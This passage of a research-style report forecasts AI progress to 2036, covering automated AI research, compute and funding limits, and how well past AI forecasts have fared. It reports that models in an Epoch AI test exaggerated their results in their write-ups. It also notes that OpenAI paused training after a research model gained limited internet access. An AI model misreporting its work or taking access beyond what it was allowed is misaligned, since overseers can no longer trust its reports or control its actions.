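The dates are close together mostly because the methods share their evidence. Nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so an error in either would move several rows at once. The last row has a further weakness, because it discards the great majority of the simulations and relies on the few that produced such a fast November. Since that outcome was very unlikely under the model, those few simulations may have reached it for the wrong reasons. The group also found that the date moves later if the simulations must match a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026 as well.

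Mowshowitz quotes one extrapolation from Anthropic's automation figures, by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation is fragile because the data start with a share near zero in early 2026, and the tasks that AI took over first were probably the easiest to hand over.

### What happens when AI agents do research alone?

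Two direct tests found that AI could not yet do research by itself, even if it already accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent such a method.

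In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a less clearly defined job. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference and asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 to answer each one. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for running experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed its work as if it were a conference submission.

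The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made little progress on the questions. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and the reviewers rejected both. The agents began with ideas much like those of the human authors, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the design, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of changing course. Both runs ended with less than half of the $3,000 spent.

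This is a small test, and its reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the model and software probably weren't the main cause. Newer models have since overtaken both, and a company's internal models may be even better.

Agents do much better when a computer can score every attempt. In one of Anthropic's AI safety experiments, agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to 智东西's *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026), a Chinese report on *When AI builds itself*. The same report states that Anthropic's models chose a better next step than people did in 64% of cases drawn from real research records. People still decided which problems to work on, whether to trust a result and when to abandon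 a dead end.

These results are compatible with METR's. AI can greatly speed up a laboratory in which people choose the questions and agents build and run the experiments, but the time people spend on their part limits the speed-up. Suppose a researcher spends eight hours in every ten on engineering and two on deciding what to try and what to believe. If agents make the engineering ten times as fast, ten hours of work take 2.8 hours, an uplift of 3.6x. Even if the engineering took no time, the uplift would be only 5x. To reach Cotra's 10x, AI would also have to speed up the deciding. The two tests are therefore better evidence against full automation in 2027 than against the speed-up METR measured in 2026.

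### Compute and harder ideas

Experiments need chips, and faster AI researchers don't increase the supply of chips. How much this matters depends on whether better researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Under Cotra's square-root rule, they always can to some extent, so ten times the labour makes software progress 3.2 times as fast and a hundred times makes it ten times as fast. If every new idea instead needs a fixed amount of compute to test, extra researchers add nothing once the chips are fully used.

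Tom Davidson, who developed one of the early models of AI-driven acceleration, reconsidered the compute limit after METR's assessment. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he argues that the strictest form of the limit is now hard to defend, because progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled even though its growth in compute has not accelerated. This argument depends on METR's guess that AI labour caused most of the acceleration. Davidson also thinks it quite plausible that the limit will take effect a little later. Some algorithms may work only in very large models, in which case even very clever researchers can't discover or benefit from them until they have more training compute.

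Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. The finding also covers only one year, and power, money and regulation could all limit the supply of chips over the decade to 2036.

Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will fully automate AI research soon, because models are better at it, and improving faster, than he had realised. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence, and writes that it "could go either way". Even if progress did not keep accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

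His position fits the evidence better than the AI Futures Project's. METR's assessment shows that AI can raise the pace, but the acceleration will last only if E stays above 1 as ideas get harder to find and compute gets scarcer, and no one has measured whether it does.

### What would faster research do to the other dates?

Even a steady doubling of the pace of AI progress would not bring the median expert forecast for AGI within the next decade. The median LEAP expert put AGI, if it comes this century, at 2050, which is 24 years after the end of 2026. If the experts assumed the old pace, and every developer now moves twice as fast and keeps doing so, the same progress would take 12 years and bring AGI at the end of 2038. At 1.4 times the old pace, METR's figure for all developers, it would arrive in early 2044. The experts may already have allowed for some speed-up, which would make the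 change smaller. To bring the median within the next decade, progress would have to average about 2.4 times the old pace until the end of 2036.

Faster progress at AI companies also might not carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving an AI system's score on a research benchmark, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. The loop can run on narrow capabilities alone. An agent can try a thousand changes to a training program overnight and keep those that score best, but it can't test ways of getting missing receipts from site managers nearly as quickly. If AI gets better at such work only as fast as companies can collect examples and feedback, SAR could make AI researchers obsolete in the capability sense years before any AI can replace the bookkeeper. The 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 assumes that this gap would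 be very short.

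## What could slow AI progress before 2036?

AI companies have increased the compute they use to train leading language models about fivefold every year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). To keep this up, they need more chips, electricity, money and training data. None of these can grow at its recent rate until the end of 2036, and courts, voters or governments may hold companies back sooner. How much a slowdown should change the forecasts depends on when it happens and how much AI progress relies on compute.

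### Compute, chips and electricity

The table shows what recent growth would require if it continued. Most of the rates come from *Trends in AI* and from Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned. The chip row uses Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as its unit.

| Input | Growth per year | Needed by 2030 | Needed by 2036 | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations in the largest training run | 5x | 10²⁹ | 10³³ | Must slow to the growth rate of chip supply by about 2030 |
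| World stock of AI chips | 2.5x | 2 billion H100s | 500 billion H100s | Slows when spending levels off |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1x | 10 gigawatts | 860 gigawatts | At least several gigawatts |
| One leading company's yearly compute spending | 4x | $15 trillion | 500 times world output | Between $400 billion and $4 trillion |
| Training data | 2.7x | 140 times the 2025 amount | 56,000 times the 2025 amount | Public human-written text may run out before 2030, but companies have partial substitutes |

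Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 2030 figure is 200 times that.

Training compute can't keep growing faster than the supply of chips for much longer. In 2025 a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it lasted. If training compute grows fivefold a year and capacity 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 100% around the end of 2030. The limit would come sooner because companies also need chips to serve their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that if the two companies start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After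 that, their compute can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

Companies have also been training each model for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI argues that training runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that the trend would reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about threefold. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

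Memory may be scarcer than processors. Three companies dominate the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of working memory, and the investment bank Jefferies expects shortages to give them unusual power over prices, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). So far, shortages haven't stopped rapid growth in the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory as well as processing speed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

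Before 2030, the electricity problem is mostly one of getting power to data centers. A 10-gigawatt training run would need more power than all but the largest power plants generate, but companies can split a run between sites, and they can build gas generators or solar panels with batteries instead of waiting for the grid. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert expects AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, about seven times its share in 2025. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency warned that grid connections were holding up growth, and that planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceeded what their grids could support, according to Asianet Newsable. The trend could not plausibly continue to 2036, when it would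 require 860 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the electricity that Epoch AI expects the whole world to use in 2030.

### How many more tenfold increases can the world afford?

Money is probably the firmest limit on AI progress. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including both training and running models. That is a rate of about $40 billion a year, and this spending has been growing fourfold a year.

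One tenfold increase would bring the company's spending to $400 billion a year in about May 2028. That is roughly half of what the largest cloud companies together are spending on buildings and equipment in 2026, which Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts at $777 billion. A second increase would bring it to $4 trillion around the start of 2030, or between 3% and 4% of world output. The world economy could perhaps support one company spending that much, but hardly three or four. Another tenfold increase, to $40 trillion, would take more than a third of world output, and no investor could finance that unless AI had already made the economy far larger.

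Financial analysts expect even less. According to the consensus Vanguard reports, the cloud companies' investment will reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. That leaves room for only one tenfold increase by a leading AI company. The cloud companies are also running out of their own money. The Decoder reports that their investment has been growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by only 23%. By late October, the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web.

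Analysts have underestimated spending before. Their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, as The Next Web (2026) reported that month. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It could still become one later, because money may be plentiful for the first tenfold increase and unavailable for the second. One to two more tenfold increases is therefore a reasonable estimate, which would end the rapid growth in spending between 2028 and 2030.

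Compute would keep growing after that, but much more slowly. Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a company with a flat budget would need almost six years to get ten times the compute, compared with about 17 months if its compute grew fivefold a year.

### Training data

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The datasets they use for this have grown 2.7-fold a year, and *AI in 2030* estimates that they could use up the public stock of human-written text before 2030. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock tenfold, but if datasets kept growing at the recent rate, that would delay running out by only about two years and four months.

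Synthetic data, which AI models generate themselves, is the more important substitute. To train its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek used an estimated tens of millions of tokens (word fragments) of human-written problems with checkable answers. The model produced trillions of tokens while training on them. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to stop progress in software and mathematics before 2030, but it may slow progress in jobs like bookkeeping, where much of the skill lies in dealing with people and nobody has recorded millions of graded examples.

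### How much would slower compute delay AI?

The strictest answer is that progress slows in exact proportion. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive this from two assumptions. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Slower growth in compute then reduces both:

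future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

They applied this rule to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This delayed the one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% success, and by seven years at 80% success. AI has since progressed faster than their baseline, so those dates are too late, but the rule still applies to newer figures. The next table starts from the 40-hour horizon of November 2026 and assumes that compute growth halves at the start of 2029.

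| Working-year horizon (2,000 hours) | No slowdown | Compute growth halves in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | July 2028 | July 2028 |
| 80% success, doubling every 3.6 months | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 50% success, doubling every seven months | March 2030 | May 2031 |
| 80% success, doubling every seven months | July 2031 | January 2034 |

The slowdown delays distant milestones by years but doesn't delay those AI reaches before it begins. It therefore widens the disagreement between people who expect fast progress and those who expect slow progress.

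The evidence for strict proportionality is mixed. Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, although the gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. But strict proportionality also implies that horizon growth can't speed up unless compute growth does. Since 2024, horizons have grown about twice as fast as before with no matching acceleration in training compute, so researchers can evidently find improvements that don't depend on more compute.

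*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that better algorithms add the equivalent of another threefold increase, and that improvements after pretraining add a further threefold. If compute growth halved (to about 2.1-fold a year) and the other two continued, overall progress would slow by only a fifth. The actual slowdown would probably be between a fifth and a half, because experiments need chips but progress also depends on ideas. Whitfill and colleagues' rule also excludes a runaway loop in which AI improves its own software, so it can't show whether automated research would make up for scarce compute.

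### Was the speed-up since 2024 a one-off?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers have used it heavily since 2024 to produce reasoning models. One argument for expecting a slowdown is that the compute used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing as fast as it has. It started so small that developers could multiply it many times over without adding much to the total cost of training. Once it takes a large share of training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

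Suppose reinforcement learning took 1% of training compute in September 2024, and its share and total training compute each grew fivefold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning would then grow 25-fold a year. Its share would reach 5% in September 2025, 25% in September 2026 and 100% in the summer of 2027. After that, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total training compute, which is fivefold a year. If the share had started at 0.1%, this slowdown would come in early 2029.

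The data so far show no slowdown, although some people who made this argument in early 2026 expected one during the year. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models, at 14 points a year compared with 6 for models without reasoning. METR's time horizons were still doubling about every four months in November.

These results are evidence against an early slowdown but not against the argument, since the invented shares above would also produce no slowdown before 2027. AI's growing help with research may also be hiding a slowdown. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, so gains from reinforcement learning could already be fading. Records of real work at OpenAI also showed much slower gains between June and October than METR's trend predicted, which might happen if reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on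 tasks that a computer can grade. The next year or two should be a better test of the argument.

### Pauses, lawsuits and laws

Companies' own pauses in 2026 were too short to matter for a ten-year forecast. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The two pauses together lasted less than a month, and competitors were free to carry on.

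A court order could also slow AI progress. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, the Claims Journal reported. Because they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, a complete halt seems unlikely, but even a temporary order could delay the companies by months.

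Local opposition affects the supply of compute more directly. American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November, by CNBC's count. Developers can move to places with less opposition, but a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so losing a site now reduces capacity in 2028 or 2029, when money may also be getting tighter.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, drafted a treaty in 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to enforce the limit. An agreement like this could delay AI by decades, whereas the other measures would probably delay it by months or a few years. But it is the least likely of them, because two rivals would have to verify each other's compliance.

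One possible obstacle is government restrictions on new AI systems. In a LEAP survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this didn't count as restricting a first release because both models were already on the market. The previous LEAP survey, in spring 2026, asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the institute's summary of the results doesn't include the answers.

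A ban on releasing a model is much weaker than a ban on developing one. The company can keep using the model for its own research, so the ban might barely delay milestones such as the Superhuman AI Researcher. But the company would lose sales, leaving it less money for its next round of chips, and other employers would have to wait before they could replace anyone with the model.

Many forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns and major disruptions. The AI Futures Project assumes in its dates that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and the AI Impacts survey asks respondents to assume, when estimating HLMI, that science continues without major disruption. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and a 67% chance by the end of 2033, assuming no such interruption. If there is also a one-in-four chance that governments stop development until after 2033,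 the overall chances fall to 38% and 50%. The date by which the milestone has a 50% chance moves from 2030 to 2033, although the forecaster's view of the technology is the same. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters say how their dates would change under different investment and diplomatic scenarios, which would make such assumptions visible.

### Why a missed date could mean a long wait

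Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train an AI that can do everything people can, so forecasters who build their models on compute spread their probability over a range of many tenfold increases. Their forecasts depend heavily on how quickly training compute grows through that range.

Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in training compute after the end of 2026 has a 10% chance of being the one that produces AGI, however a forecaster defines it. If compute grew fivefold a year, there would be 2.8 tenfold increases by the end of 2030. The chance of AGI by then would be 28%, having risen by about 7 percentage points a year. If spending then stopped growing and only cheaper chips added compute, there would be just one more tenfold increase by the end of 2036. The chance would rise by about 1.7 percentage points a year and reach 38%. It would reach 50% in 2043, rather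 than in early 2034 as it would have if fivefold growth had continued.

The illustration leaves out algorithmic progress, which would make all of these dates earlier but would remove the bend at 2030 only if it didn't slow down along with compute. A forecast built this way puts much of its probability in the next few years and the rest in a long tail. This is one way to arrive at dates like those in Lifland's 2025 forecast, which had a median of 2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. An uneventful 2031 would therefore be a reason to make the expected date later by much more than a year.

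Two developments could make a long slowdown less likely. AI could take over enough research that progress no longer depends on rising budgets, or it could make the economy grow so fast that a third tenfold increase in spending becomes affordable. Both require AI to become very useful before the money runs short, so the years up to about 2030 are unusually important for any forecast to 2036.

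## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". By 1985 no machine was close. Many famous forecasts since then have also predicted advances much too early, but most recent forecasts specific enough to score predicted them too late.

### Early predictions

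The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects dated quotations, lists several more predictions from Simon's generation. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

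The roboticist Hans Moravec had better evidence when he predicted in 1988 that computers would have humanlike abilities by about 2010. He based this on the growth of computing power, which continued much as he expected, but humanlike abilities did not come with it. People who extrapolate compute or time horizons today run the same risk, since those trends could continue as predicted without producing the abilities they expect.

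The archive can't show how often forecasters are wrong, because it lists only predictions that failed or are still open. To measure accuracy, someone has to choose the questions before anyone knows the answers.

### Forecasts made in 2022 and 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives scores for the first 38 questions with known outcomes. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests, and AI did better than expected on all four. On average, the specialists had given the actual results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The specialists had given that an 8.6%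 chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, after underestimating it in AI. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million. Superforecasters seem to expect slower technological change in general, which made them less wrong than specialists about carbon capture and more wrong about AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member did better than a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

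People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. The website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were too optimistic about one programming benchmark (88% against an actual 81%) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity one (62% against 82%). They were furthest off on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised total of $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

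### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd's comparison covers the longer period up to October 2026 and includes his own forecasts. He was on the LEAP panel, so some of his numbers are formal predictions he made before the results were known. The first two rows of the table concern the best score by any AI model. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
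|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | Median LEAP expert 14%, Todd 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters about 3 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

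Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI progress on FrontierMath was still more than three years ahead of his forecast. He had expected scores to reach 97% only in 2030. His revenue forecast is the only one that may have been too optimistic, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026.

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks because the test was small. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert expected scores to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. But a reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems at the time, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems.

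Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast the midpoint between the old and new trends, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On an S-shaped curve like the ones METR and Epoch AI use, steady progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% in one period takes it to 8%, 15%, 26%, 42% and 60% in the next five. A forecaster who added two points each period would expect only 14% at the end.

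Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though according to Todd not by much. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18, a long enough delay to make most short-term predictions fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public claims about AI. Of the five settled by September, only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

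### The grading of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Because the scenario includes many numerical predictions with dates, the project could later calculate how fast real progress was compared with the scenario. On its scale, 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

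In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were also correct, including that AI assistants for everyday errands would struggle to find users.

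By July 2026 the estimate had risen to about 0.75, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 0.7 to 0.9. The scenario's main event, the step from automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at a constant pace of 0.65, and from spring 2027 to spring 2028 at 0.9. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't treat these dates as a forecast, because they expect growth in compute and staff to slow down and AI's help with research to speed up progress.

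A pace below 1 does not mean the group's forecasts were too early by the same proportion. As Todd notes, *AI 2027* describes the course of events its authors thought most likely, and in a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the most likely date comes before the median. The scenario was also too slow in places. It put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

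### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The 2023 answers had put the date at about 2050, so researchers seem to have moved it later less than two years before AI solved such a problem.

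In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. On 8 September OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved another, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, and the agents showed that it can stop being smooth, or "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem, using a model that OpenAI has not released, and that the proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The work took 88 hours and at least $10 million of computing, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but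 prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as experts on the subject.

On 6 October OpenAI published solutions to more than a hundred other open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes mathematicians' responses. Tim Santens had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that two solutions on very different subjects used a technique from his own papers.

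On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. The collaboration took about six weeks. Alpöge supplied the initial strategy, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed it the day after the announcement.

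Other forecasters came closer than the surveyed researchers, but not by much. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. The panel gave 20% by 2030 and 10% by 2027. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

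A miss of 28 years does not by itself prove bad judgement. If the chance of a solution had been the same every year, even odds by 2054 would have implied a chance of about 4% by September 2026, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen. The miss is more significant because the same people, and others, also expected progress later than it came on many other questions about mathematics and programming.

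The wording of the question also matters. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) can't resolve until an AI "operating independently" has solved one of the problems and a peer-reviewed journal has published the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider awarding a prize until two years after publication. Only 17 people had given forecasts on the Metaculus question, with a median of December 2035.

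Todd had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In mathematics that gap turned out to be small, perhaps because computers can check proofs, as they can much software. This is a reason not to expect equally large surprises in work that computers can't check. But people can explain away any success after the fact. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have named solved Millennium problems as a sign it was time to panic. He objects to people who now choose a new test each time AI passes the old one. His objection is fair against anyone who once treated mathematics as the test of general intelligence, but has less force against those who always said that jobs would change slowly for other reasons.

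### Jobs and growth

Forecasts of slow economic change have been accurate so far. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or total employment by now, and it has not had one.

The best-known wrong forecast overestimated AI's effect. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. The United States now has more practising radiologists than it did then, as The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions notes, and the profession is short of staff. In 2012 the investor Vinod Khosla expected technology to replace 80% of what doctors do within a decade, but the number of doctors grew over that period. Hinton erred partly by moving from the capability sense of "obsolete" to the occupation sense without arguing for the second.

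Still, it was not hard to predict correctly that little would change in 18 months, because employment and GDP usually move slowly. In the 2022 tournament, a formula that predicted no change did at least as well as the typical participant. But the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which had a smaller share, grew almost fivefold in 2025, and even people who expected very fast progress had not foreseen it. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. The revenue growth is the main evidence that models are becoming useful faster than the sceptics predicted.

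### Should forecasters move their dates earlier?

It makes sense to move a forecast earlier if it reflects the pace of progress before 2024, as the AI Impacts date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence does. But people who made forecasts in the second half of 2026 had probably seen how fast AI has improved since then, so moving their forecasts earlier would count the same evidence twice. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had already raised their estimates of AI's importance by that spring.

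Forecasters can also easily overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for AI's 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would be less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance that it would be more than about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March, Cotra considered her median much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

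If the best models had a horizon of 40 hours on 20 November, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will have a horizon of about 52 hours at the end of the year. Her January median would then be about half the correct figure, and her March guess about double it. The measurements are too uncertain to tell which forecast was better.

The recent underestimates also share a cause. Scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, as well as the time horizon, rose faster than expected because reasoning models kept improving at tasks with checkable answers. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have underestimated all three, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent errors would be.

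Long-range forecasts add another bias, because the first ones to be settled always make forecasters look too cautious. A forecast that an event will happen in 2054 can be settled by the end of 2026 only if the event has already happened, which means the forecast was too late. If the forecast is accurate or too early, nobody will know for decades.

### Who does the grading?

Todd and the AI Futures Project graded their own work, and both had to make choices that affected the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 0.58 to 0.66 when they averaged their predictions by category, but a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84 when they counted every prediction equally. They could also compare time horizons with two different curves, because the graph they published in 2025 contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph and 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the model they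 had meant to show. They disclosed the error and used the less flattering average as their headline figure. A less scrupulous group could have used the same data to report that its forecast was almost exactly right.

Outside graders have biases too. AI Forecast Ledger picks the loudest claims, which are unlikely to be the most careful ones. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes less than a second, "either now or in the near future". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions marks this as false based on a 2021 deadline, but Ng gave no date and the archive chose the deadline itself. The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey are better evidence than any of these, since they fixed their questions in advance and scored everyone the same way.

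### From eighteen months to ten years

Even a fair score over 18 months is little guide to who will be right about 2036. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views about risks to humanity by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests this may be because some people with late dates expect benchmark scores to rise as fast as everyone else does, but think the scores are weaker evidence of how close AI is to doing every job, a disagreement that benchmark results can't settle.

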